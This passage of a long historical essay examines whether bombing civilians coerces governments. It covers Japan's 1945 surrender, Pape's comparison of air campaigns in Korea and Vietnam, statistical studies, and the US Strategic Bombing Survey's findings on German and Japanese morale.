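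American army analysts had reached a similar conclusion soon after the war. An opinion piece on History News Network quotes a classified 1946 War Department study, which found it "almost a certainty" that Japan would have capitulated when the Soviets entered the war. But the analysts already knew that Japan had surrendered within days of the Soviet entry, so their confidence is weak evidence by itself.

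Japan could plausibly still have surrendered in this case. Hasegawa expects that by early September the Soviets would have held Manchuria, southern Sakhalin, the Kurils and possibly Korea. Stalin would then have pressed for part of Hokkaido, and the Americans, worried about their own losses on Kyushu, might have agreed. The Emperor had wanted the war to end since June, and every week of delay would have given a communist power a larger say in the future of the throne.

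Without the bombs, the generals would still have had their plan to defend the beaches. Umezu thought on 9 August that the Soviet attack had not ruined it, and Anami's side held out even after the bombs and the Soviet attack together. The Emperor would therefore have had to overrule the army without citing the new weapon. He might well have done so by November, but he would have been less likely to do it on the first night after the Soviet attack, as he did in 1945.

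Bernstein's estimate also assumes that the Americans would have continued the blockade and the conventional bombing. So even if Japan had surrendered without Hiroshima and Nagasaki, its civilians would have been hungry and under attack at the time.

### If the Allies had promised to keep the Emperor

On 2 July Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, gave Truman a draft of the Potsdam Declaration that would have allowed a constitutional monarchy under the existing dynasty. The draft also anticipated a Soviet declaration of war, and the army planners who worked on it thought the ultimatum would be most effective if the Allies issued it just as the Soviets attacked. The published declaration contained neither provision.

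American officials disagreed about whether to make the promise. Stars and Stripes' *Would Japan have surrendered without the atomic bombings?* names Stimson and Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Japan, among those who wanted to keep the Emperor in some capacity, and Dean Acheson and Archibald MacLeish among those who wanted him gone. ISSF's *Roundtable XXIII 18*, a discussion of a book by the historian Marc Gallicchio, describes how this split followed domestic politics. Conservatives hoped that softer terms would end the war before the Soviets gained much territory. Liberals blamed the Emperor as well as the militarists and wanted to remake Japanese society completely, so the promise could mean giving up a war aim, even though it put no American lives at risk.

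Hasegawa thinks an early guarantee might have brought an earlier surrender, but he doesn't think Japan would have accepted immediately. The army would still have demanded its other three conditions, and might have rejected a constitutional monarchy as a betrayal of the kokutai. Japan's request on 10 August supports his caution. After Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the Soviet attack, the government still asked the Allies to preserve the Emperor's powers as a sovereign ruler, including command of the armed forces. Even the American specialists on Japan who had argued for softer terms objected. If Stimson's offer fell short of what Tokyo wanted in August, it probably would not have satisfied Tokyo in July.

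Hasegawa combines the guarantee about the dynasty with Stalin signing the Potsdam Declaration, which might have mattered more. On 29 July Molotov proposed that Truman invite Stalin to sign, and Truman refused. If Stalin had signed, Tokyo would have known more than a week before Hiroshima that it had no mediator. Togo would then have had to consider the Allied terms at once, and the guarantee would have made them easier to defend. The generals would still have opposed him, and the Emperor would have had to overrule them without the bombs or the Soviet attack to strengthen his case.

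A promise would probably have been most useful in August, when the Emperor had already decided to surrender but the government spent days arguing over what "subject to" meant in the Byrnes reply.

### Explanations that combine causes

Pape's formula shows why it may be a mistake to look for the one event that ended the war. The made-up numbers in the last section gave Japan a 30 per cent chance of winning better terms by battle and a 20 per cent chance of getting them through mediation. Suppose that the bombs reduce the chance in battle to 20 per cent, by making a decisive battle less likely, and that the Soviet attack rules out mediation. The value of resistance, R, is then:

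| | No Soviet attack | Soviet attack |
|---|---|---|
| No atomic bombs | 17 | 3 |
| Atomic bombs | 9 | −7 |

The government surrenders only if both events happen. The Soviet attack lowers R by more than the bombs do, but only because of the numbers chosen. Other numbers could give the bombs the larger effect or make one event enough by itself.

In this example the bombs work as denial, but punishment could have had the same result. After the Soviet attack R is only 3, so raising the expected cost of resistance from 27 to 31 would also push R below zero. The same increase would have left R above zero while the government still had its other hopes. This could explain why Japan endured months of fire raids but surrendered soon after Hiroshima, even if its leaders did not see the atomic bomb as very different from those raids.

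Both sides of the debate accept some of this. On History News Network, Hasegawa wrote that he agreed with Asada about the cumulative effect of Hiroshima and the Soviet attack. Kido had compared the peace and war parties to the sides of an evenly balanced scale, which the bomb tipped towards peace. Hasegawa borrowed the comparison and said the Soviet attack then toppled the scale completely. This account still leaves out the fear of revolution at home, which the historian Jeremy Yellen has emphasised. Bernstein notes that Yellen treats this fear as one cause among several, and criticises Fuller for ignoring the others.

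Recent books have not ended the argument. Richard Overy's *Rain of Ruin* (2025) covers the firebombing of Tokyo as well as Hiroshima and the surrender, which is sensible because by August Japan's leaders were reacting to months of destruction as well as to the events of one week. Ross Mahoney (2025), in *#BookReview*, quotes Overy's remark that no surviving records of the American war effort have had so much "close forensic scrutiny". If that is true, historians are unlikely to settle the question by rereading the same papers, and would do better to study the palace records and Anami's diary. Engelsberg Ideas' *Truman's impossible atomic calculus* (2026), a review of a book by James M. Scott, stresses how stubborn Japan remained even when it faced annihilation, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which a single blow was enough.

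A combined explanation in which different pressures moved different people best fits the evidence. The loss of the Soviet Union as a mediator moved Togo, the bomb and the danger to the throne hurried the Emperor, and the Emperor's decision moved the generals. On this account, civilian suffering contributed to the surrender, chiefly by making the court afraid of revolt, but it had not been enough by itself in the five months before Hiroshima.

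| Explanation | Main evidence | Would it make Japan a success for punishment? |
|---|---|---|
| The bombs made leaders fear losing more cities | The Emperor's words on 8 and 14 August | Yes, though the burning of more than sixty cities had not been enough |
| The bombs made an invasion unnecessary, and so made Ketsu-go useless | Suzuki's testimony of December 1945 | Mostly no; this is denial, though it relied on the power to destroy cities |
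| The Soviet attack ended hopes of mediation and threatened the throne | Togo's telegram of 7 August; Suzuki's reported remark of 13 August | No |
| The Emperor lost faith in the defence of the beaches | His inquiries in June and his complaints on 10 August | No; this is denial |
| The court feared a revolt by hungry and bombed civilians | Yonai's remark of 12 August; Kido's warning to Suzuki | Partly; civilian suffering mattered, but no revolt took place |
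| The bombs or the Soviets gave leaders an excuse | Yonai and Konoe each called such an event a godsend | No; the excuse made surrender easier, but the motive came from elsewhere |
| Several pressures combined | The deadlock on 9 August; Kido's 1967 interview | Partly; punishment helped, but only alongside other pressures |

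## What do comparisons of many bombing campaigns show?

In Japan the fire raids, the blockade, the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much civilian suffering alone contributed to the surrender. Comparing many campaigns can help, because in some wars civilians suffered terribly while their army was fairly safe, and in others the army was failing while most civilians were in little danger. The best-known comparison is Pape's in *Bombing to Win*, and most later work either builds on it or criticizes it.

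### How Pape chose and coded his cases

Pape looked for every strategic air campaign in an international dispute from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991, and found thirty-three. He left out disputes over small stakes, such as the British bombing of Quteibi tribesmen in Aden in 1934 to make them pay a 500-dollar fine and hand over some caravan raiders. He also left out cases where one side had all the military power or the target may not have noticed a threat. For example, he excluded President Truman's sending of B-29 bombers to Britain during the Berlin blockade, because there is no evidence that Soviet leaders took it as a threat to attack. A threat could count without any bombing, as the Soviet threat to Britain and France did during the Suez crisis of 1956.

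Pape split a campaign into separate cases if conditions changed during it, as they did when Germany bombed Britain in 1940. This brought the total to forty cases. He then rated each target's vulnerability on two scales.

| Level | Civilian vulnerability | Military vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Some individuals are at risk, but most people need not change their daily lives | There is some risk, but the target needs no extra military measures |
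| Medium | Large parts of the population have to adapt, for instance by evacuating | The disputed territory is in danger, but extra measures could reduce the danger |
| High | At least 1 per cent of the population may die despite the best precautions | Extra measures cannot assure success, though the target may still inflict heavy losses |
| Very high | At least 5 per cent of the population is at risk | The target is almost certain to lose the territory |

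Pape found sixteen successes in forty cases, counting a case as a success if the target met the attacker's demands before its final defeat. He also rated how vulnerable civilians were in each case. He rated Britain in 1917 "medium" because between 100,000 and 300,000 Londoners commonly sheltered in the underground railways on raid nights, and Ethiopia in 1936 "high" because the war with Italy killed about 225,000 people, or 2 per cent of the population.

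| | Military vulnerability high or very high | Military vulnerability medium or lower | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian vulnerability high or very high | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 16 |
| Civilian vulnerability medium or lower | 8 of 9 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 24 |
| All | 14 of 17 | 2 of 23 | 16 of 40 |

Among attempts without nuclear weapons, a third succeeded whether civilian suffering was severe or not. Including the four nuclear successes (Japan in August 1945, Korea in 1953, Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962) raises the success rate to half where suffering was severe and leaves it at a third where it was not. Military vulnerability made a large difference. Among the conventional cases, twelve of the fifteen targets with high military vulnerability conceded, and none of the other twenty-one did.

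The fairest test of conventional punishment comes from wars in which civilians were in great danger but the target's military position was still tolerable. Pape lists six such cases, and the target held out in all of them: Ethiopia in 1936, China from 1937 to 1945, Britain from September 1940, Germany from 1942 to 1944, Japan before August 1945, and the Afghan rebels of the 1980s. Denial can be tested fairly in the nine cases where the target's military position was bad and civilians were not in great danger. Eight of those targets conceded, and the exception was the Spanish Republic in 1939, which fought until its army collapsed.

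The denial theory correctly predicts thirty-seven of the forty outcomes. It is wrong about Spain, Germany in 1945, and the refusal of Britain and France to abandon Poland in 1939. Pape compares this score with tossing a coin, which is a lenient comparison. Always predicting failure would have been right in twenty-four cases, though the theory still does much better than that.

The military scale has a more serious problem. A government that is "almost certain" to lose the territory is already close to defeat, so it is not very surprising that it often gives the territory up. Pape also assigned the ratings himself, knowing how each war had ended. The result for civilians is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because a 1 per cent death toll does not by definition make a government likely to refuse to give in.

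### Korea, 1950–53

The Korean War appears twice in the list. When armistice talks opened on 10 July 1951, the Communist side wanted a return to the old border at the 38th parallel and the departure of all American troops. It dropped the demand about troops on 25 July. On 26 November it agreed to divide the country along the existing front, which lay north of the parallel in most places. Civilian suffering is a poor explanation for these concessions, because the Americans had suspended their punishment bombing at the end of 1950 and did not resume it until April 1952. Pape credits the ground troops and the aircraft supporting them, which had shown by mid-June 1951 that they could hold their line against any counter-offensive.

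The war then went on for more than a year and a half because the United States refused to return prisoners who did not want to go home. The United States suffered another 63,200 casualties, including 12,300 dead, before the Communist side accepted the US position on 4 June 1953.

The US Air Force's own history credits this last concession to the bombing of irrigation dams in May. The early raids flooded fields of young rice, but the North Koreans then lowered the water behind the dams and stationed labour battalions beside them to fill the craters. A direct hit on the Kuwonga dam on 21 May caused no flood, and neither did repeated attacks on two other dams in June. A third of the rice crop did not depend on irrigation. The North Koreans had learned to limit the damage within about a week, so it's hard to believe that the threat of famine brought about the concession.

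Pape thinks the nuclear threat is a better explanation. On 21 May the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that if the talks collapsed, the United States would probably fight harder and might extend the war. Dulles assumed the message would reach Beijing. American negotiators presented "final" terms on 25 May, and the other side accepted them ten days later.

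The timing is suggestive, but the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had already proposed on 30 March, two months before the threats, that prisoners who refused repatriation should go to a neutral state. Stalin had died only weeks before that proposal, and other historians think his death led the Soviet Union to press its allies to settle. Nehru later denied passing on any nuclear threat, and no Chinese document shows how the leaders in Beijing understood the American signals. Japan in 1945 is also disputed, so two of the four nuclear successes in the table are doubtful, and the table is weak evidence that nuclear threats to civilians work where conventional ones fail.

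### Vietnam and the raids of December 1972

According to Pape, North Vietnam was almost immune to bombing in 1965–68, when it was fighting a guerrilla war, but became vulnerable in 1972 because it had switched to a conventional invasion.

In the 1960s North Vietnam had little industry to lose. The bombing did about $370 million in measurable damage, while the country's allies sent about $600 million in economic aid and another $1 billion in military aid. After the bombing destroyed the main power stations, two thousand portable generators replaced them. Only a tenth of the population lived in major towns. The North was also already bearing heavy losses in the war. At least 600,000 Communists died between 1965 and 1974, about 3 per cent of the pre-war population, and the bombing added few deaths by comparison.

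On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam sent 120,000 troops into South Vietnam with more than 600 tanks and artillery pieces. An army of this kind used several thousand tons of fuel and ammunition a day, compared with a few hundred in 1968. From May the American bombing campaign Linebacker I cut overland imports from 160,000 to 30,000 tons a month, and mines nearly closed the port of Haiphong. Northern gunners around the besieged town of An Loc fired about 8,000 shells a day in April and fewer than 300 a day by early June.

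On 8 October, with the offensive beaten, the North's negotiator Le Duc Tho dropped the demand that a coalition government replace the South Vietnamese president, Nguyen Van Thieu. The two sides had a complete draft two weeks later. Thieu then demanded sixty-nine changes to it, and Hanoi began to back away from it as well.

President Nixon responded with Linebacker II, often called the Christmas bombing. From 18 December, American aircraft dropped about 20,000 tons of bombs on and around Hanoi and Haiphong. On 29 December the North Vietnamese government said it was willing to resume serious talks, and all sides signed the agreement on 27 January 1973.

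In Pape's account, the North had used a pause in the bombing to rebuild its supply lines, and the December raids wrecked them again, which showed that another conventional offensive would fail too. He points out that the targets were rail yards, storage depots, power plants, airfields and missile sites, and that by North Vietnam's own count the raids killed 1,318 people in Hanoi and 305 in Haiphong. An estimated 125,000 Communist troops died in the South that year. Pape rejects the popular belief that the raids terrorised the North into signing, though some American journalists compared them to the fire bombing of Dresden. He also rejects other writers' view that the raids had little to do with Hanoi and were meant to reassure Thieu that American bombers would defend him.

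Pape is very probably right that mass terror did not produce the settlement. But his denial argument is less convincing for December than for the summer, since by then there was no offensive to stop. The American demands were also modest. The final text made about a dozen mostly cosmetic changes to the October draft and let Northern troops stay in the South. A government might accept such terms again just to stop the bombing around its capital, which would be a small success for punishment. Pape treats the whole of 1972 as one case, so his table does not separate the effects of that year's campaigns.

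Some critics say that the United States succeeded in 1972 only because it had started asking for less. Pape answers that in early May, while North Vietnam's army was still advancing, Hanoi refused even to discuss a ceasefire that would have left it with more land than it held in October. This is a good answer, because the terms had not improved by October but Hanoi's military outlook had become much worse.

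### A statistical test with more cases

The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested the argument on every attempt at coercion by air power from 1917 to 1999. The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quotes their count, in which 19 of 53 attempts succeeded. That is 36 per cent, close to the 40 per cent in Pape's list.

Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, used a probit model, which estimates how each of several factors changes the chance of success while the others stay the same. In outline it looks like this:

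Pr(success) = Φ(a + b₁M + b₂C + b₃G + b₄L)

- M is the target's military vulnerability.
- C is its civilian vulnerability.
- G is its type of government.
- L records whether the attacker demanded a change of leadership.
- Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Horowitz and Reiter found that success was more likely when the target's military vulnerability was higher, so b₁ is positive. Civilian vulnerability and type of government had no effect. Demanding a change of leaders made success less likely, so b₄ is negative. That fits the extended version of Pape's formula, where S is the leaders' expected loss from surrendering. Demanding their removal makes S about as large as it can be.

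This confirmation is not fully independent, because any list of air campaigns between 1917 and 1999 will include largely the same wars. The samples are also small, so "no effect" can mean that the effect was too small to detect. In Pape's conventional cases, four of twelve attempts succeeded where civilian suffering was severe and eight of twenty-four where it was not. With so few cases, the true difference could be around thirty percentage points in either direction. The difference for military vulnerability, twelve of fifteen against none of twenty-one, is far too large to be due to chance.

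*Time Bombs* (Allen 2007) examines how long bombing campaigns lasted between 1917 and 1999, counting each as over when the target gave in or the attacker gave up. Campaigns tended to end sooner if either side was a democracy. This is compatible with the finding that the target's type of government does not affect success, since a campaign can also end quickly because the attacker gave up.

*Air Campaign Duration and the Interaction of Air and Ground Force* (2015) examines how sending ground troops affects the length of a bombing campaign. Troops may lengthen a campaign of selective strikes, perhaps because the attacker has then lost the chance of a quick, clean victory. They seem to shorten less selective campaigns, possibly because air and ground forces work better together. Allen and Vincent's *Bombing to Bargain?* (2011) found that the intensity of the bombing, its length and outside mediation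 all mattered in NATO's 78-day campaign against Serbia in 1999.

The statistical samples used by Horowitz and Reiter and by Allen end in 1999. Pape's 2022 article examines later cases individually, including Afghanistan in 2001, Iraq in 2003 and the war against Islamic State. He concludes that air power succeeded in these wars by working with ground troops against enemy forces. He allows that punishing civilians may have had a coercive effect in only one campaign, the one against Serbia, and even there he thinks the threat of invasion is the more likely explanation.

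### Threats that worked before any bombs fell

A list of bombing campaigns is biased because it leaves out governments that gave in to threats alone. Suppose an attacker threatens to bomb the cities of a hundred governments. Thirty give in at once. The attacker bombs the other seventy, and fourteen of those give in later. Someone who studied only the bombing campaigns would find that bombing worked in 20 per cent of cases. But the attacker got its way in forty-four of the hundred cases, thirty of them by threats alone. The seventy governments that were bombed were the ones that cared least about being bombed, or cared most about what the attacker was demanding.

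Pape partly avoids this problem by counting clear threats as well as actual campaigns. The most important is Germany's threat in 1938, which succeeded when Britain and France pressed Czechoslovakia to give up the Sudetenland. A British government committee had estimated in 1937 that a German air offensive would kill 600,000 people in sixty days, and leaders still believed the figure during the crisis. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain had also written privately in March 1938 that one had "only to look at the map" to see that Czechoslovakia was beyond saving. Civilian and military vulnerability were both high, so the case does not show which one mattered.

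In April 1939 the British Air Staff expected German bombers to drop 700 tons of bombs a day in the first two weeks of a war, which on the usual assumptions meant 35,000 casualties a day. Britain and France still went to war over Poland that year, which suggests that fear of bombing was not enough to make them back down.

It is harder to correct for threats that nobody recorded, or that were too vague for Pape to include. He thinks leaving out vague threats probably makes threats against civilians look more effective than they are, because vague threats are often not very believable. But if quiet hints made some governments comply, leaving them out could make threats look less effective than they are. Even counting every threat would not give a fair measure, since attackers choose whom to threaten and may avoid governments they expect to refuse. Pape mentions a study by Walter Petersen in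 which 24 per cent of compellent threats succeeded, compared with 63 per cent of deterrent ones. The difference disappeared once Petersen allowed for the losses each side expected from a war.

### When do states start to attack civilians?

Selection also affects which wars include attacks on civilians. The political scientist Alexander Downes argues in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* that states attack civilians when they grow desperate to win a long war of attrition and save their own soldiers' lives, or when they mean to conquer and annex the land the civilians live on.

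Both conditions bias the comparison against punishment. A long war of attrition usually means a stubborn opponent, who would probably resist any strategy. An attacker who wants to annex territory is demanding something few governments would give up under any pressure. Some of the failures in Pape's table may therefore be due to the kind of war in which states bomb cities, rather than to the bombing itself.

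*Denial vs. Punishment* (2017), a working paper by the economist Keisuke Nakao, describes a bias in the opposite direction. It presents a mathematical model of war and no new data on bombing. Two sides start with two military units each, and in every round each side chooses denial, punishment or surrender. Denial gives a side a chance to destroy one enemy unit, and the chance is higher if that side has more units. Punishment destroys no units but hurts the enemy more than denial does, especially if the punishing side still has both its units. The war ends when one side surrenders or has no units left, and the winner takes a prize.

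In a made-up example, suppose the prize is worth 100, a round of denial does harm worth 5 to its victim, and a round of punishment by a side with two units does harm worth 20. When the sides are equal, each has an even chance of winning a battle. When one has two units and the other has one, the stronger side wins two battles in three. For simplicity, assume that when both sides choose denial, one of them wins the battle.

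1. With one unit each, both sides expect to get 45 from fighting on: half the prize, minus the cost of one round.
2. A side with one unit facing an enemy with two has a one-in-three chance of reaching that even fight. If the enemy uses denial, fighting on is worth a third of 45, minus 5, which is 10. The weaker side fights.
3. If the stronger enemy switches to punishment, the weaker side needs three rounds on average to win a battle. It would suffer 60 to reach a position worth 45. Fighting on is now worth −15, so it surrenders.
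4. If the enemy had tried the same punishment at the start, when the target still had both its units, the target would have needed two rounds on average to win a battle. It would have suffered 40 to reach a position in which, by step 3, its enemy would surrender and give it the whole 100. Fighting on would have been worth 60, so the punishment would have failed.

In Nakao's model, the same punishment fails against a target at full strength but works against one that has already lost half its forces. Nakao concludes that denial largely decides who wins, while punishment can affect how long the loser holds out. Belligerents in the model also switch to punishment late, once they are winning. In real wars, this would make attacks on cities coincide with victory even where the victory had other causes.

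This qualifies the sceptical view of punishment but does not overturn it. If Nakao is right, bombing civilians could sometimes shorten a war that the attacker was already winning, and a table that records only whether the target gave in would not show this. But the model shows only that this is possible. It assumes that punishment cannot weaken an army, which guarantees the result that denial matters more for the outcome. Nakao also cites earlier statistical studies, which found that punishment strategies tend to make wars longer. Those studies treated each side's strategy as fixed for the whole war. This may have hidden the effect of switching strategy late in the war, but nobody has shown that it did.

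Downes's and Nakao's arguments can both be true, since some states attack civilians because they are stuck and others because they have nearly won. The two biases would then partly cancel out, but there is no good reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

### Disputes about the categories

*'Bombing to Win' at 25* (Venable and Lukasik, 2021) reviews the main objections to the comparison. Barry Watts argued that Pape's view of war was too linear and left too little room for chance, uncertainty and the things that go wrong in any operation. John Warden, a retired US Air Force colonel who championed attacks on leadership, thought that Pape undervalued those attacks and paid too much attention to armies in the field. He argued that many conflicts are about more than territory.

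Venable and Lukasik add that the categories overlap. Military leaders are part of the armed forces, so killing them could count as decapitation or denial. In the 1991 Gulf War, American planners attacked Iraq's electricity supply mainly to disable its air defences and communications, but they did not object to the effect on civilians. A single bomb on a power station could therefore fall into three categories.

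This is a serious problem for sorting campaigns by what the attacker intended. It matters less for the table, because Pape rated the target's vulnerability regardless of the attacker's intent. Watts's point about chance is true of every war, but chance alone would not produce twelve concessions in fifteen cases on one side of the table and none in twenty-one on the other.

Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman raised a different objection, that Pape gives strategic bombing no credit for reinforcing other kinds of pressure. Even if punishment never works alone, it might help make a government that is already losing concede. The combined explanation of Japan's surrender depends on something like this. But among Pape's conventional cases, targets in a bad military position conceded in four of six cases where civilians were also in great danger, and in eight of nine where civilians were safer. These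 cases are far too few to show that adding punishment does harm, but they provide no evidence that it helps.

Deciding what counts as success is harder. Mueller (2007), in *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, defines successful coercion as compliance that would not have happened without the coercive effort. That requires judging what would have happened otherwise, which may be impossible to do with certainty even long afterwards. Many targets also meet some demands and refuse others, and Mueller thinks it is better to ask what a campaign did and did not achieve than to argue over whether it succeeded. In 1972, for example, North Vietnam dropped its demand for a new government in Saigon but kept its army in the South.

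A yes-or-no rating at least lets other people check the result and see how much it depends on a disputed case. Poland in 1939, for example, counts as a success for Germany in Pape's table, although the Polish government went abroad without surrendering. Rating Poland a failure would lower the success rate of conventional attempts with severe civilian suffering from a third to a quarter, but the rate for targets with high military vulnerability would fall only from twelve in fifteen to eleven in fifteen.

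Denial, the strategy that works best in these comparisons, is hard to separate from ordinary fighting. Mendes (2019), in *Air Power Meets Clausewitz*, questions the premise that coercion is fundamentally different from war, and Mueller says that the best way to convince an enemy that it will lose is usually to make sure that it will. Pape accepts that there is a grey area but thinks an observer can still tell coercion from outright defeat. In his 2022 article, he also concedes that successful coercion seldom takes much less time or money than complete victory would have.

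Venable and Lukasik object that this way of counting leaves out how bombing can help an army. The table lists the campaign against Germany as a failure because Allied troops had to fight all the way to Berlin, yet the historian Adam Tooze found that attacks on German industry and transport after September 1944 had devastating and immediate effects on the war economy. Their objection is fair when the table is used to decide whether air forces are worth having. But Venable and Lukasik are defending attacks on the enemy's means of fighting, and they agree with Pape that bombing meant to turn civilians against their government is unlikely to work.

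## Why do bombed governments usually hold out, and when do they give in?

Douhet expected bombed civilians to force their government to make peace. For that to happen, bombing has to lower civilians' morale, they have to act on their discontent, and their rulers have to give in. After the Second World War, American researchers could check much of this by questioning the people their air forces had bombed.

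### The morale surveys of Germany and Japan

The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) draws on interviews with 3,711 civilians in June and July 1945. They lived in 34 towns that had received anywhere from no bombs to almost 50,000 tons. Interviewers asked one group directly about the raids, but had the other talk about the war in general first, to avoid prompting them to bring up bombing. The study also uses 2,200 captured letters and the reports on public mood that local informants had written for Nazi officials.

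Its companion, the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947), draws on about 3,150 interviews conducted in November and December 1945. The sample excluded anyone who had served in the armed forces during the war and residents of Hokkaido, Shikoku and part of Kyushu, but the areas and groups it covered made up about 86 per cent of Japan's civilians.

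Both surveys asked people after their country's defeat how they had felt before it, and the interviewers worked for the victors. A quarter of Japanese respondents gave no answer when asked what they had thought of Americans during the war. The Japanese answers about casualties implied that bombing had killed about 900,000 people, nearly three times the estimate of 330,000 from Japanese official sources. Comparisons between groups who answered the same questions are therefore more reliable than the percentages, as the German report points out.

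Even so, bombing clearly made people miserable. About nine in ten Germans called it the hardest thing civilians had endured, and people in unbombed towns said so almost as often as people in bombed ones. About 58 per cent said they had reached a point where they did not want to go on with the war, and another 13 per cent said they had never wanted it. In Japan, the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey found that 64 per cent had felt personally unable to go on at some point before the surrender. The largest group of these blamed air attack, while a quarter blamed shortages and fewer than a tenth blamed military defeats. But 28 per cent of the Japanese said they had never been willing to stop, including one young housewife who had been ready to give up her children and fight to the death.

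Even among the Japanese who still thought their country could win decisively, 43 per cent were personally unwilling to continue the war, mainly because of shortages and what the raids had done to their own lives.

These results conflict with the popular idea that bombing unites people behind their government. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, writing on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, argued that a century of strategic bombing had reliably produced solidarity instead of rebellion. She is right about the lack of rebellion. But when the German researchers closely studied 500 of their interviews, they found that bombing had raised morale temporarily in only 2 per cent of people and permanently in none. In both countries people tended to direct their anger at their own leaders. Interviews after a defeat could easily miss an early burst of defiance, as the researchers concede in the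 German report. It would be better to ask people during the raids, as pollsters have done in Ukraine. Still, the surveys are good evidence that a government can survive bombing without its people rallying to it.

### The most heavily bombed towns

If more suffering steadily increased the pressure for peace, people in the worst-hit towns should have been the most eager for the war to end. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey divided German towns into four groups by the weight of bombs dropped on them.

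| Bombing of the town | Average tons of bombs | News of raids elsewhere weakened will to continue | Listened to Allied radio | Median date of first believing Germany would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 30,000 | 72% | 36% | August 1942 |
| Medium | 6,100 | 79% | 35% | April 1942 |
| Light | 500 | 79% | 38% | August 1942 |
| None | 0 | 71% | 27% | October 1942 |

The will to continue and radio listening changed with the first 500 tons and got no worse after that. People in the moderately bombed towns lost hope of victory four months earlier than people in the lightly bombed ones, and they were also more weary of the war. But on both of these measures morale was no worse in the towns that received five times as many bombs. (The dates in the last column are probably too early. Few people can say exactly when they changed their minds, and after losing a war it is tempting to remember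 having seen it coming.)

The researchers suggested two reasons why the heaviest bombing added so little. First, many of the people with the lowest morale had left. Allied raids drove nearly five million Germans from their homes, most of them after June 1943, and those still away in the summer of 1945 were not there to be interviewed. Second, those who stayed often became apathetic, which made them easier for the regime to control.

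Personal loss did lower morale steadily. Of the people who had suffered no injury, bereavement or damage to property or health, 59 per cent still had high morale by the researchers' index, compared with 35 per cent of those who had been injured or had lost a close relative. But dropping more bombs on a town did not greatly increase the share of people who suffered seriously in some way. Among those interviewed, it was 67 per cent in moderately bombed towns and 72 per cent in heavily bombed ones.

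The report concluded that the Allies would have lowered German morale further with lighter raids on more places, which was close to Trenchard's plan of 1918. It was probably right about that. The report also suggested that, with better research and propaganda, the effect on morale might have been "perhaps even crucial". The evidence for this is much weaker, because Germans whose morale had fallen did so little to stop the war.

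Only about a third of Germans said they had got used to being bombed, though people often give this as the reason civilians endure it. Most foreign workers in German cities did get used to it, perhaps because they expected the bombers to bring their liberation. Among Germans, leaving town and giving up hope seem to have been more common responses.

### Why so few people protested

Apathetic people are unlikely to revolt. In April 1945 Domei, Japan's official news agency, told the government that people were too busy finding food to care much about the war and that their attitude was "let someone else do it". About 8.5 million Japanese, roughly a quarter of the urban population, left the cities. They spread alarming news and used up some of their hosts' food, but leaving also let them save themselves without confronting anyone. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey describes people who became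 increasingly absorbed in their own urgent problems and could not organise.

Bombing didn't stop people from working altogether. Three in five Japanese workers admitted to missing at least a day in 1945, but they usually gave illness or family needs as the reason. Most would still go to work, or the authorities could still make them go, even when damaged factories and missing materials left them little to do. In Germany, people in heavily bombed towns missed an average of 24 days in 1944, compared with 17 in unbombed towns, and some of those absences were because bombs had stopped people from getting to work.

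The police arrested many of those who did more. In 1944 the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, arrested about one in every 1,200 German adults for a political or religious offence. The number of death sentences, most of them for political offences, rose sharply in every year of the war.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2020), in *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*, used the records of this repression to measure whether bombing produced active opposition. They compared the bombing of more than 900 German towns with where and when resistance began in the cases of almost 2,000 people tried for treason in 1943 and 1944. The offences ranged from defeatist remarks to plots to kill Hitler. Because the Allies might have bombed places that were already more rebellious, the researchers used wind speeds over each town, which changed how heavily the Allies bombed it but should not otherwise have affected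 resistance. They found that doubling the weight of bombs raised the number of resistance cases by 4.8 per cent. The increase was 8.3 per cent where reception of the BBC's German broadcasts was best, and almost zero where it was worst. Raids probably persuaded people more if they had also heard a believable account of how the war was going.

This counts against the view, which the paper attributes to Richard Overy, that bombing bound Germans more closely to the regime. It also fits the morale survey. If each doubling of tonnage has the same effect, going from 500 tons to 1,000 adds as much resistance as going from 15,000 to 30,000.

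But the effect is small. On these figures, eight times as many bombs would have produced only about 15 per cent more cases. The court tried fewer than 2,000 people in the two years, in a country of about 70 million. Court records also leave out anyone the police did not catch. A rise in cases could reflect more policing after a raid, although the researchers checked for this and did not find it. Adena and colleagues argue that the Gestapo's efficiency largely explains why there was no mass uprising. This is plausible but hard to test, because there is no wartime Germany without the Gestapo to compare with.

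Repression can't be the whole explanation, because Britain held out in 1940 without a secret police force like the Gestapo. Horowitz and Reiter found that the target's type of government made no difference to whether air campaigns succeeded. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey had supposed that a losing government would decide more quickly in a country like the United States, where public opinion has regular ways of reaching politicians.

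Bombing may have done more damage through its effect on the armed forces. Adena and colleagues also followed 352 of Germany's most successful fighter pilots, who shot down an average of 1.9 Allied aircraft a month. After the first raid on their home towns, pilots shot down about half an aircraft fewer a month on average and were less likely to be killed or captured, which suggests that they were taking fewer risks. This helped the Allies by weakening Germany's defences, which is how denial works.

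Soldiers also matter because they are usually the ones who can bring down a wartime government. In a 2026 essay, *The Air Power Illusion*, Pape contrasts bombed regimes with Russia's in the First World War, which collapsed after terrible defeats broke up whole units and sent armed men home angry at the Tsar. Germany's collapse in 1918 was similar. As VoxEU's *How Allied bombing and propaganda undermined German morale during WWII* notes, it involved a mutiny by soldiers and sailors as well as a popular rebellion, and nothing like it happened under the much heavier bombing of the Second World War.

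### Low morale and government policy

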